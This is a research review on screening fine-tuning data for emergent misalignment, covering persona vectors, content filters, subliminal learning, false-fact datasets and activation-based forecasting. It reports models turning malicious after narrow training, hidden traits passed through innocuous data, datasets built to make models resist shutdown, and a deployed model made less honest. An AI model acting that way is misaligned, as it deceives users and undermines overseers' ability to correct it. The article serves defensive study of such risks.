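# Screening fine-tuning data for misalignment nobody has named in advance

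## How fine-tuning data changes a model, and how the data is usually screened

Fine-tuning trains an existing language model further on a smaller dataset chosen for some purpose, such as answering customers' questions or writing code in a particular style. The data usually consists of prompts paired with the answers the model should learn to give. Developers use this training to change how the model does the task in the data, but it sometimes also changes the rest of the model's behaviour, which they expect to stay roughly the same. A narrow dataset can give a model a new disposition, meaning a tendency to behave a certain way across many situations, and the disposition may have little visible connection with the data.

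Developers screen fine-tuning data before they train on it. Most screens are fixed-trait screens, which look for traits that someone has listed beforehand, such as malice or flattery. They can miss a disposition that nobody thought to list. An open-ended screen would look for any notable change in disposition, but it is harder to build.

### What training does inside the model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the network computes a long list of numbers called an activation, which can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. After the last layer, the model gives every possible next token a score called a logit. To convert a token's logit into a probability, the model raises e to the power of that logit, then divides the result by the sum of the same exponentials for all possible tokens. If only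 two tokens were possible, with logits 2 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.88 and 0.12.

Fine-tuning raises the probability of the tokens in the training answers. For each of those tokens, the training program computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the token's probability, and adjusts the model's weights slightly to lower the loss. The model uses the same weights for every prompt, so an adjustment that lowers the loss on medical questions also affects its answers to questions about money or politics. Many experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of added ones.

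### Emergent misalignment: the case of bad medical advice

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) includes examples from a dataset of bad medical advice. In one, a person with diabetes asks about the pros and cons of sometimes skipping insulin. The good answer is that skipping doses is unsafe and can cause a life-threatening condition. The bad answer recommends skipping every third dose so that the pancreas can try to make insulin again. A model trained on thousands of such bad answers will predictably give bad medical advice, but it will also behave in surprising ways on other subjects.

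In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of several fields, including health, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set of answers separately and tested the results on 44 prompts, one of which asked what the model would do as ruler of the world. Every set of wrong answers produced a model that often showed malicious intent or promoted illegal acts. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model fine-tuned only on wrong car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Training on correct answers had no such effect, so the wrong answers caused the behavior, not fine-tuning itself. The subtly wrong answers, which are harder to catch by reading the data, led to slightly more of this behavior than the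 obviously wrong ones.

This effect is called emergent misalignment, which means broad harmful or deceptive behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow dataset. Betley and colleagues first described it in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), after fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security holes. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues define it more strictly. They require that both the test prompt and the harmful content lie outside the field of the training data, and that the change not be merely a loss of ability. By this definition, a model trained on bad medical advice does not show emergent misalignment if it only gives more bad medical advice. This matters for interpreting the OpenAI result, because 10 of the 44 test prompts concerned health.

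The same data affects some models more than others. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight openly available models on thirteen datasets that others had used to cause the effect, and scored the change on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible behaviour). Ministral-3-14B averaged 0.565 and Qwen3.8-27B averaged 0.001. The researchers suspect that the Qwen model's unusual architecture left LoRA little to act on, in which case its score would reflect the training method as much as the model. Either way, a judgment about a dataset applies only to the training method and starting model (the model before the fine-tuning in question) used to test it.

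Researchers disagree about the cause. Wang and colleagues found internal features that correspond to misaligned characters, including a "toxic persona", and could raise or lower misalignment by strengthening or weakening them. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea of a switch to an evil character. They measured each test prompt's distance from the centre of the training data in the starting model's activations, and found that nearer prompts tended to draw more evil answers after training, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Some of the damage can therefore be predicted before training. But their measure ranks prompts by how badly a harmful dataset will affect them, and they did not use it to tell harmful datasets from harmless ones.

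### Subliminal learning

A careful reader can see that something is wrong with bad medical advice, but *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) describes training data that passed on a trait without any visible sign of it. Cloud and colleagues instructed a "teacher" model to love owls, had it produce sequences of numbers, and removed any visible reference to the trait. A "student" model fine-tuned on those numbers also came to prefer owls.

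Subliminal learning works mainly when teacher and student share a starting model, although *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites recent work in which a trait passed between different models when the prompts covered many subjects. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, obtained the effect only with low-rank training. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), it appears reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models when they are fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, but OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains them.

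### Screening by reading the examples

The most direct screen is a content filter. The developer lists harms and uses a classifier built to recognise them to score each training example, prompt and answer together. The developer drops examples that score above some threshold, or rejects the whole dataset if too many do.

An LLM judge does the same job with a general-purpose language model, which receives the example and written instructions for grading it. Judges also grade the answers of models after training, and most figures for emergent misalignment come from them. Domingues and colleagues use a judge that scores answers from 0, the strongest form of the bad behaviour, to 100, full alignment, and they count anything below 30 as misaligned. They average all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each, instead of using the single number it writes. For example,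 if the judge assigns a probability of 0.7 to a score of 20 and 0.3 to a score of 40, the result is 26.

Filters and judges do well on harm that is plain in the text. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, ran the safety classifier Llama Guard and a GPT-4o judge over datasets of bad medical and bad financial advice, and the two flagged between 76 and 99% of the examples. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, gave another classifier, WildGuard, a mixture of good and bad advice in equal parts. Its AUROC was 0.9998. (AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so that 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

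However, how harmful an example looks does not reliably predict how it will affect a model. In another experiment, Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned a model only on bad career advice, and about 45% of its answers to general test questions were misaligned. Removing the fifth of the data that WildGuard rated most harmful made no significant difference. When they instead removed a different fifth, chosen by estimating how much each example contributed to the misaligned answers, the rate fell to about 40%. This shows that WildGuard was not ranking the examples by their effect on the model. But the estimate requires a model that is already misaligned, so it cannot replace a filter before training.

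### Screening with persona vectors

The other usual screen uses the starting model's activations. Chen and colleagues introduced it in *Persona Vectors* (2025). A persona vector is a direction in activation space that stands for a named trait.

To make one for the trait "evil", the developer writes instructions that tell the model to be evil and others that tell it to avoid evil, and then puts the same questions to the model under both. In *Persona Matters* (2026) there are five wordings of the instruction for each side and 20 questions. For every answer the developer records the activations at one layer, often near the middle of the network, and averages them over the tokens of the answer. The persona vector is the difference between the two group means:

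v = (mean activation over answers that show the trait) − (mean activation over answers that do not)

The subtraction removes most of what the two groups have in common, such as the subject of the questions, and leaves what distinguishes the evil answers from the rest. It works only if the model will write evil answers. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tried to extract an "evil" vector from gpt-oss-20b, but the model refused to write those answers, so they could not do the subtraction.

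With v in hand, the developer can score data without any training. Take a training example with prompt x and answer y, and let the starting model write its own answer y′ to the same prompt. Write a(x, y) for the activation on the training answer and a(x, y′) for the activation on the model's own answer. The score of the example is

v · (a(x, y) − a(x, y′))

where the dot means projection onto v: multiply the two lists of numbers entry by entry and add up the products. The score of a dataset is the mean over its examples. A high score means that the training answers lie further in the "evil" direction than what the model would have written anyway, so that training on them should push it that way.

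The formula's second term requires generating the model's own answers, which takes time. Kowal and colleagues scored 1,000 examples in 142 seconds with the full formula and in 57 seconds without that term. However, the shorter formula can give high scores to data that resembles what the model already writes, even though the model would learn little from it.

They also showed what one must assume to treat the score as a prediction. The formula follows from a standard estimate of a training example's influence under some drastic simplifications, such as assuming that a push the model receives on a training prompt carries over unchanged to every other prompt. In their tests, the projection scores did well when the training data resembled the test questions and were less reliable when it did not, as with wrong solutions to school mathematics problems.

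### A dataset that scores zero

A small example shows the more basic weakness. Suppose activations have only three dimensions and the developer screens for two traits. The vector for evil is (1, 0, 0), and the vector for sycophancy, the habit of flattering and agreeing with the user, is (0, 1, 0). The third axis represents a trait nobody has listed, such as discouraging users from asking anyone else for advice. The dataset has three examples.

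| Example | Activation on the training answer | Activation on the model's own answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.2, 0.5, 1.9) | (0.1, 0.6, 0.4) | (0.1, −0.1, 1.5) |
| 2 | (0.4, 0.3, 2.2) | (0.5, 0.1, 0.1) | (−0.1, 0.2, 2.1) |
| 3 | (0.3, 0.1, 2.0) | (0.3, 0.2, 0.2) | (0, −0.1, 1.8) |
| Mean | | | (0, 0, 1.8) |

The projection of the mean difference on the evil vector is 1 × 0 + 0 × 0 + 0 × 1.8 = 0, and its projection on the sycophancy vector is also 0, so the dataset passes. Yet according to the same formula, training on it would push the model 1.8 units along the third axis. A third persona vector, (0, 0, 1), would have detected this, but the developer would have had to think of the trait to make that vector.

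In practice, a new disposition will seldom lie at an exact right angle to every vector on the list. If the shift of 1.8 had a cosine of 0.2 with the evil vector, the dataset would score 0.36 for evil. That score might fall below the threshold, or it might get the dataset flagged for the wrong trait. Adding more vectors has limited benefit, since eight vectors cover at most eight directions out of thousands. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found that their own eight vectors failed to tell a more damaging dataset from a less damaging one, and they conclude that this kind of detector cannot screen for failures that nobody anticipates.

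### What an open-ended screen has to do

An open-ended screen has to detect that something has changed, which is simple in the example. A developer can compute the length of the mean difference, 1.8, without naming any trait or knowing what the third axis stands for. But a dataset of recipes in rhyme might produce a shift just as long, so the screen also has to identify what changed.

A sparse autoencoder can help describe in words how fine-tuning changed a model. It is a second network that represents an activation using a few active features from a very large set, and a person can interpret many of these features by reading the texts that activate them. Wang and colleagues found the toxic persona by comparing such features before and after fine-tuning. This is a form of model diffing, the search for systematic differences between two models.

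Even with a correct description of how a model changed, someone still has to judge whether the change matters, or write rules for judging it. A habit of rhyming and a habit of discouraging users from seeking other advice could be equally large and equally well described, but only the second is a reason for alarm. The judgement can also depend on the purpose of the fine-tuning.

A developer can screen the data at two points. Screening before any training uses only the data and the starting model, as the content filter and the persona-vector score do. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) also screens at this point. It condenses the starting model's activations on the training data into a vector, then adds that vector to the model's activations on test questions to imitate the effect of training. These methods take little compute, but they only predict the effect of training.

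The alternative is a pilot run, a short or small fine-tuning run on the candidate data to see its effects before the full run. This gives the developer an actual changed model to examine, but it requires some training, and the run may be too small to show the effect. A small sample can be enough when the data is overtly bad advice. Paulo and colleagues found that a random 5% of their career dataset, about 300 examples, misaligned the model as much as the whole dataset did, while 1% was not enough. Because harmless data changes a model too, a pilot run also needs a comparison. This is usually a benign control run, a pilot run on comparable data that the developer believes to be harmless.

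## What screens with a fixed list of traits miss

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues, whose content screens caught most of the overtly bad advice, also asked whether data with no harmful content can misalign a model and whether the usual screens would catch it. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about school mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports.

### Wrong answers at five levels

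To make the data, the researchers instructed the model to answer questions incorrectly, then to rewrite each answer three times, making it more wrong each time. GPT-4.1-mini rated every answer for wrongness from 1 to 10, and the researchers sorted the answers into five levels. For a trivia question about where to see the Eiffel Tower, a level-1 answer is Madrid, a level-3 answer is London, and a level-5 answer is that the tower is floating in the Gulf of Mexico.

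They trained a separate model on each level in each domain and asked it two sets of general questions, one that Betley and colleagues had used for emergent misalignment and one from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In mathematics, training on the mildest wrong answers led to 4% misaligned answers and training on the worst led to over 60%, with little loss of general ability.

The researchers think the cause is a conflict between what the model learns to say and what it believes. They measured belief with a multiple-choice question that offered the correct answer and one wrong answer from each level, and recorded the probability the model gave each option before training. The less probability it gave to the wrong answers, the more misaligned it became after training on them. The correlation was above 0.8 in every domain on the Betley questions and above 0.7 on the AISI questions.

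A developer can take this measurement before training, so it works as a predictor for data of this kind. But it requires knowing the correct answers, and it would also flag accurate corrections. When a country changes a law, for example, the new fact contradicts what the model learned earlier, just as a falsehood would.

Persona vectors also detected wrongness in the data. The researchers projected the twenty datasets (four domains at five levels of wrongness) onto vectors for eight traits, using the activations of a smaller starting model, Qwen2.5-7B. Within each domain, the scores for dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism rose with the level of wrongness. But the domains had different baselines, and the sports data scored below zero for dishonesty even at its most wrong. Across all twenty datasets, the scores' correlation with measured misalignment was 0.05 for dishonesty, 0.55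 for overconfidence and 0.78 for machiavellianism.

A developer with two versions of the same dataset could therefore use the dishonesty vector to tell which was more wrong, but could not use it to set one threshold for all datasets. The Machiavellianism vector did much better, but the developer would have had no reason to choose it in advance.

### One false fact in two framings

Few developers would train a model on nonsense, but many update a model's knowledge. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues therefore turned to datasets that each change a single fact. They kept 12 facts that the starting model clearly treated as true and wrote two false datasets for each.

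The United Kingdom's vote to leave the European Union illustrates how the two datasets differ. For the "instructed-false" dataset, the researchers told the model to answer questions about the referendum incorrectly, always as if Remain had won by 52% to 48%, and never to admit that this was false. For the "immersive-false" dataset, they described a world in which Remain had won, and the consequences, and told the model that it knew this to be true. They removed these instructions before training and kept only the questions and answers. The two sets of answers were similar in length and asserted the same falsehood.

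The instructed-false version produced the more misaligned model for all 12 facts on the Betley questions and for 11 on the AISI questions, where the two versions tied on a fact about mitochondria. The gap was wide for the facts about Pluto and the largest ocean, and close to zero for three of the others.

### What the screens found

The researchers ran the content screens on seven of the 12 facts, taking 400 answers from each dataset. They included good and bad advice for comparison.

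| Dataset | Flagged by Llama Guard | Flagged by the GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|
| False facts, highest of any dataset | 2.25% | 1.25% |
| Good medical advice | 18.3% | 0% |
| Prudent financial advice | 48.8% | 0% |
| Bad medical advice | 75.8% | 95.5% |
| Risky financial advice | 97.3% | 99.0% |

Among the false-fact datasets, the instructed-false dataset on the referendum scored highest on both screens, and most of the others scored zero on both. Llama Guard's results for the advice call for some caution because it flagged almost half of the prudent financial advice, so it was partly responding to the subject. The GPT-4o judge didn't make this mistake, but it still let the false facts through. In a sense this was correct, since its task was to find harmful text and the false-fact datasets contained none.

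A simple classifier that only counted words told the two framings apart 89.3% of the time. But when the researchers trained it on six facts and tested it on the seventh, its accuracy fell to 59.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. It had mostly learned phrases tied to particular facts, which would not help a developer recognise the more damaging framing in new data.

The persona vector test compared each false dataset with a matching one that stated the true fact. Both framings scored higher than their true counterparts on hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness, so the vectors detected falsehood. But they did not show which framing would do more damage. A developer would also find this comparison hard to repeat, because data from an unknown source does not come with a matching true version.

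One trait, sycophancy, did distinguish the two framings. The instructed-false data scored higher on it for all seven facts, by between 0.24 and 0.56 standard deviations. Dishonesty scores differed clearly on four facts and manipulativeness scores on three, while the difference in evil scores went in the wrong direction on three.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues do not trust the sycophancy result. To produce the instructed-false data, they told the model to assert a claim and never qualify it, which is already compliant behavior. The vector may have detected traces of those instructions rather than anything that causes misalignment, and the researchers would not expect the same signal in data written another way. They also singled out sycophancy from eight traits after seeing the results, which is another reason for doubt.

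### Two different failures

A list of traits can fail because the harmful trait is not on it, or because a listed trait shifts but does not predict the harm. The false-fact experiments are evidence of the second problem. The models gave broadly misaligned answers, which an "evil" vector is meant to predict, and "evil" was one of the eight traits. Adding a ninth trait would not by itself have fixed this. The researchers based their warning about unanticipated failures on how the detector works and did not test it on such a failure.

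*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) gives a better example of a missing trait. It describes earlier work in which training on outdated names for birds made a model behave as if it were living in the 19th century, which a developer is unlikely to have put on a list beforehand. The paper also mentions a dataset of business skills that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7, which turned out after deployment to have made the model less honest. Nobody suspected that data, but dishonesty is on most lists, so a dishonesty vector might have flagged it.

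Ye and colleagues built 6,575 datasets that look like ordinary training data but produce an unexpected behaviour, such as resisting shutdown. They picked eight target behaviours in advance and searched for data that would cause them, so their collection shows how innocent such data can look, but not how many behaviours nobody has listed yet. Even with eight behaviours, testing every model for every one was impractical, so they tested each model for its target behaviour and used a sample to estimate how often other behaviours also appeared.

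### The belief that survives training

One measurement did track the damage in the false-fact experiments. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used a truthfulness probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations on a statement and scores how true the model represents it to be. For each fact they computed

surviving belief = (mean score of true statements − mean score of false statements) ÷ standard deviation of scores on unrelated prompts

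Suppose that, after training, the true statements average 1.5, the false ones average 0.5, and the standard deviation is 0.5. The surviving belief is then 2, and the model still represents the old fact as true even though it now says the opposite. If both averages were 1, the surviving belief would be 0.

Among models trained on instructed-false data, those with more surviving belief in the truth were more misaligned. The correlation was 0.96 on the Betley questions and 0.77 on the AISI questions. Both figures rest on only about a dozen facts, and the 0.96 appears to exclude the Pluto fact, where the model was more misaligned than its surviving belief would predict. Immersive-false training pushed the surviving-belief score below zero in most models, meaning they represented the falsehood as true. This is consistent with immersive-false training doing less damage.

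Surviving belief is a possible cause of misalignment, not a trait, so no list of traits would include it. Something else about the framing must also matter, because the immersive-false models were less misaligned than the instructed-false ones at the same level of surviving belief. Answers written under an instruction to be wrong may carry some trace of deliberate lying, which the model then learns.

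A more basic problem is that the measurement cannot distinguish the two datasets before training. It scores the starting model's belief in a fact, and both framings concern the same fact, so the scores are identical. They differ only after training, when a developer could ask the model the alignment questions instead. The measurement could still be useful after a pilot run for a knowledge update, where the developer knows which fact has changed and can write true and false statements about it. For a large dataset of unknown content, the developer would first have to find out which of the model's beliefs the dataset contradicts.

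### Do harmful datasets share a direction?

A fixed list could still work without being complete if all harmful data pushed a model in the same direction, because a single vector could then catch harms that nobody had named. In 2025, Soligo and colleagues compared models that had become misaligned through training on different harmful datasets. They computed a misalignment direction from each model's activations, much as one computes a persona vector. According to Li and colleagues, who re-examined the claim of a shared direction, these directions mostly had cosines above 0.8 with one another, where 1 would mean the same direction.

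*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) also supports the idea. Before any harmful training, Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read identical answers in four domains, once after a prompt presenting the speaker as reckless and once after one presenting the speaker as careful. The differences in activation overlapped across the domains hundreds of times more than expected by chance. Removing the shared part from the activations throughout training on harmful data cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random part of the same size had no effect. Removing the shared part also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the data, so it may have blocked learning more generally.

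In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) compared three misaligned versions of a small Qwen model and found that three of the five most important attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, were the same in all three. When they replaced the output of each model's top five heads with the corresponding output from the starting model, misaligned answers fell from 50.7% to 12.5% in the model trained on risky financial advice, and by less in the one trained on medical advice.

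However, much of this evidence comes from the same three datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless recommendations for extreme sports. In all three, a user asks for advice and gets a bad answer. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with data in other formats, including the insecure code that first revealed emergent misalignment. They also used a dataset of unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and rewrote some of the data as code without changing its content.

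| Starting model | Datasets compared | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

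The result for unpopular tastes supports the idea of a shared direction, since that data looks harmless and its direction still had a cosine of 0.80 with the one for medical advice. But putting the same medical advice into code lowered the cosine to 0.46, and the direction for insecure code had almost nothing in common with the one for medical advice. Li and colleagues then removed the insecure-code direction from the activations of the Olmo model trained on medical advice. This should have reduced misalignment if the two datasets shared a direction, but misalignment rose from 4.48% to 15.28%.

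Li and colleagues' results conflict less with Nadaf's than they seem to. Nadaf found that code also had the common structure when he prompted a model before any harmful training, whereas Li and colleagues compared models after training. When Nadaf compared trained models with each other, he used only those from the three advice datasets, where Li and colleagues also found high similarity.

A shared direction would not automatically make a good screen either. Nadaf measured how far the first step of training would move the model towards misaligned answers. Insecure code scored 0.0192 and harmless chat scored 0.0233, while a random direction scored almost zero, so a screen based on this measurement would have rated the chat as the greater risk. The measurement did distinguish insecure code from the same code presented as teaching material, but making that distinction again requires a matched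 comparison.

The shared direction is therefore a good reason to add one more vector to the list, especially when the data consists of advice. It is much less useful for detecting a change like the 19th-century persona, which need not resemble malice or recklessness.

### How far a longer list would help

The other option is to write a longer list. Zeng and colleagues assembled 53 traits to audit two open models. The traits cover general character as well as the behaviour of clinicians, primary school teachers and AI agents. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) lists 240 traits, including "speculative", "dramatic" and "acerbic". A language model wrote the contrasting instructions for each trait, so a developer could extend the list with little human effort.

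Computing time is a larger burden. Zeng and colleagues estimate that a full test of one trait, including trials of the vector at several strengths, takes around 10 GPU-hours. At that rate, their 53 traits would take 530 GPU-hours and a list of 240 would take 2,400. The developer would have to repeat the tests for each new starting model. Scoring a dataset afterwards takes little computing, but each added trait raises the chance of a false alarm.

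gpt-oss-20b refused to write "evil" answers, so Zeng and colleagues took the vector from a fine-tuned version of the model instead. This worked, but they had to know which trait they were looking for.

Even a list of 240 traits would cover only a small part of the activation space. The activations of Qwen2.5-14B have 5,120 dimensions, so if a dataset shifts them in a random direction, k independent vectors will on average capture k/5,120 of the shift's squared length. That is 0.16% for eight vectors and 4.7% for 240. In the earlier example, where the shift had length 1.8, a list of 240 traits would capture a component of length about 0.39 (1.8 times the square root of 0.047), and a list of eight would capture one of about 0.07.

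An actual list should do better than random directions would, because many unlisted traits will resemble listed ones. But the listed traits also resemble each other, and 240 trait vectors cover fewer than 240 independent directions.

The best result for a fixed list came from one with only seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) used this list to monitor models during training rather than to screen the data. They saved copies of four models at intervals and used neutral prompts to measure how far each copy had moved along each trait. A statistical model then turned the seven measurements into a predicted rate of misalignment, and they flagged any copy with a prediction above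 6%.

On three datasets kept out of the calibration, the seven-trait screen missed 4 of 217 dangerous copies (1.8%) and wrongly flagged 5 of 251 safe ones (2.0%). With seven traits unrelated to safety instead, such as humour and formality, it missed 36.9% of the dangerous copies. A single "evil" vector missed few dangerous copies but flagged about a quarter of the safe ones.

This shows that a list can work well even when no single trait matches the harm, because the statistical model can learn which combination of trait movements goes with it. Three of the traits (honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility) led to the same decisions as all seven, so the length of the list mattered little.

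Having examples of the harm did matter. Nghiem and colleagues calibrated their monitor on 624 copies from 48 training runs, each with a measured rate of misalignment. When they left the datasets of harmful advice out of a larger calibration set, the monitor missed 7.6% of dangerous copies. When they also left out the extreme-sports data, the only other dataset that had made all four models dangerous, it missed 68%. One version of the monitor missed every dangerous copy when used on a larger Qwen model without recalibration. Developers have no labelled examples of a disposition that nobody has thought of, so the low error rates are weak evidence of how well the monitor would detect one.

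## Predicting a dataset's effect without training on it

A developer who could predict a trained model's answers could check them for anything odd without first listing traits to look for. *From Data to Behavior*, by researchers at Zhejiang University and the National University of Singapore, defines a narrower task called Data2Behavior. The task is to estimate how often a model would show some unintended behaviour after training on a dataset, using only the dataset and the starting model.

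### Imitating training with an average activation

Their method is called Manipulating Data Features (MDF). The starting model reads each training example, and the developer records its activation at every layer on the example's last token. By that token the model has processed the whole example, so the activation serves as a summary of it. Averaging over all n examples gives one vector for each layer l:

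h(l) = (h₁(l) + h₂(l) + … + hₙ(l)) ÷ n

The starting model then answers test questions. While it does so, the developer multiplies the average by a factor α and adds the result to the model's own activation a(l) at every layer:

ã(l) = a(l) + α · h(l)

Finally, a scorer Φ grades the answers, for example 1 if an answer shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not. The forecast is the mean grade:

P = mean of Φ(answer written with ã) over all test questions

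The model's weights never change. The researchers assume that h(l) contains faint traces of whatever is unusual about the data, and that adding h(l) makes them strong enough to affect the answers.

They found such traces in data designed to pass on a hidden preference for New York City. They used the logit lens, which converts an activation from a middle layer directly into next-token probabilities. Near the start of the examples, the probability of "New York City" was about the same as on neutral data, but further in it was higher.

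### How close the forecasts came

The main test used subliminal learning datasets for four preferences. The examples looked harmless, such as a continued list of numbers or the answer "AAB" to a request for a rhyme scheme. The researchers asked Qwen3-14B for its favourite animal, leader or place and counted how often it named the target.

| Target | Before training (%) | After training (%) | Forecast (%) |
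|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 30.0 | 25.8 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 98.4 | 22.0 |
| United Kingdom | 5.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 3.4 | 83.0 |

The forecast had the right direction for three of the four targets, while a keyword search and a GPT-4o judge both found nothing in the data, even though the judge's instructions explained subliminal learning and specified which preference to look for.

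The forecast was much worse at predicting the size of a change. All four predicted increases were between 7 and 13 percentage points, while the actual changes ranged from a fall of 72 points to a rise of 89. The gap was similar for Qwen2.5-32B, where the forecast for pandas was 23.2% and the rate after training was 63.4%.

Training on neutral data cut the preference for New York City even further, to 0.8%, so the drop probably came from something the two training runs had in common rather than from the hidden preference in the data. A benign control run would have revealed this, but MDF did not because it predicted no notable change for the neutral data.

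How the researchers chose α may also have contributed. They tried values between 0 and 8 and kept the one that brought out the behaviour most strongly while the model still wrote coherent text. Because α = 0 is the starting model, they could hardly predict a decrease by choosing the value with the strongest expression.

The forecast depends heavily on the choice of α. In one test on the Reagan data, it was 15.6% at α = 1, 17.6% at α = 2 and zero at α = 3, where the model began producing repetitive nonsense. The researchers also treated forecast changes below a threshold as no change, and this threshold differed between models and tasks. All four neutral datasets passed under this rule, but a developer with a new model would have to set the threshold again.

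### Forecasting unsafe answers

The researchers also tried to forecast how often Qwen3-14B would give unsafe answers to 200 attack prompts, which are written to trick a model into helping with something harmful. The starting model gave unsafe answers 40.75% of the time.

| Training data | After training (%) | Forecast (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless instructions, safety topics included | 41.85 | 47.25 |
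| Harmless instructions, no safety topics | 44.85 | 52.10 |
| Secure code | 47.85 | 45.05 |
| Insecure code | 45.40 | 44.85 |

MDF correctly forecast an increase for all four datasets, but so would a rule that always predicted an increase. It ranked the two datasets within each pair correctly, though its forecasts for secure and insecure code were only 0.2 points apart. But it gave the instruction datasets higher forecasts than the code datasets, even though they did less damage, so a single alarm threshold would have flagged the less harmful pair first. The dishonesty vector had a similar problem with wrong answers from different domains.

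It is also unclear how much of the forecast came from the content of the data. Adding a random vector lowered the unsafe rate to 35.68%, so disturbing the activations does not by itself make the model less safe. But for the instructions on safety topics, subtracting the average vector at a strength of 2 raised the rate to 48.00%, slightly more than adding it did. If the vector represented what the model would learn from that data, subtracting it should have lowered the rate.

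### Small samples and mixed data

MDF needs very little data. The Reagan dataset has 8,747 examples, but averaging over four of them gave nearly the same forecasts as averaging over 256. This works because every example carries the hidden preference. The researchers did not test datasets that mix such examples with ordinary ones, and they expect mixed datasets to be harder.

The formula shows why. Suppose each biased example contributes 1 unit along some direction and each ordinary example contributes 0. If the whole dataset is biased, the average is 1, and α = 2 adds 2 units to the model's activations. If only 5% of the dataset is biased, the average is 0.05, and the developer would need α = 40 to add the same 2 units, far above the value at which the model stops making sense. At that rate, a sample of four examples would also contain no biased ones about 81% of the time (0.95⁴).

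### Using MDF without naming a trait

Computing the average vector doesn't require a list of traits, but choosing the test questions and the scorer does. To forecast a preference for pandas, the researchers asked about favourite animals and counted the answers that named pandas. *Where do LLM values come from*, a post from the MATS research programme, makes the same criticism that the method requires knowing what type of behaviour to test for.

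A developer could try to remove this requirement by asking the model a wide range of ordinary questions, with and without the added vector, and having an LLM judge describe how the answers differ. This is an inference from how the method works, and nobody appears to have tested it.

One difficulty is that the vector represents everything about the data, including its subject and style. MDF subtracts no baseline, whereas the persona-vector score subtracts the model's activations on its own answers. If the data were rhyming recipes, the altered model might just talk about food. Comparing the results with those from a second vector, made from similar harmless data and added at the same strength, would help show which differences were unusual.

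Choosing α would also be harder. With no known behaviour to maximise, the developer would have to use the largest value that leaves the text coherent. Some effects might be too weak to notice. The altered model named Reagan only 22% of the time even when the researchers asked directly about a favourite leader, so he might rarely come up in answers to ordinary questions.

### Ranking 265 values

*Where do LLM values come from* tries to predict from the data which of 265 values, such as "intellectual property rights" and "goal orientation", will rise or fall most in a model's ranking of them after training. The ranking comes from an existing test of 43,960 questions, each of which makes the model choose implicitly between two of the values.

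For ordinary fine-tuning data, the main method uses the persona-vector formula with 265 vectors, one for each value. The researchers only compare the projections with one another. They do not take a positive projection as a prediction that the value will rise, because a value vector may have a large general component that many datasets share.

The predicted and actual rankings were mostly positively correlated, and using 1% of the data gave similar predictions to using all of it. For a dataset of buggy code, predictions from activations had a moderate correlation with the actual results, while a method based on the meaning of the text failed because the examples read as ordinary coding tasks. Still, the researchers call their overall results "somewhat inconclusive". Many of the values are correlated with the model's general tendency to refuse requests, so much of the success could come from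 predicting whether the model will refuse more or less.

The method also does not predict how much each value will change. Some value always ranks first, even when the dataset is harmless and hardly changes the model, so a developer cannot tell from the ranking whether the top values deserve attention. The list of values is still fixed, although its 265 values cover far more than most screens do.

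### Comparing chosen and rejected answers

A method from Goodfire, an interpretability company, comes closer to an open-ended forecast. It works on preference data, which contains a chosen and a rejected answer to each prompt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on these pairs by making the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) run a model with a sparse autoencoder over both answers and use a statistical test to find features that are more active in one group than in the other. Each such feature is a hypothesis about what the model will learn. The features come from the autoencoder, so nobody has to name them in advance.

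The reasoning starts from a standard result about training with a reward. If π₀(y|x) is the starting model's probability of answer y to prompt x, r(x, y) is the reward, and β controls how strongly training holds the model near its starting point, the best possible trained model satisfies

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) ÷ β)

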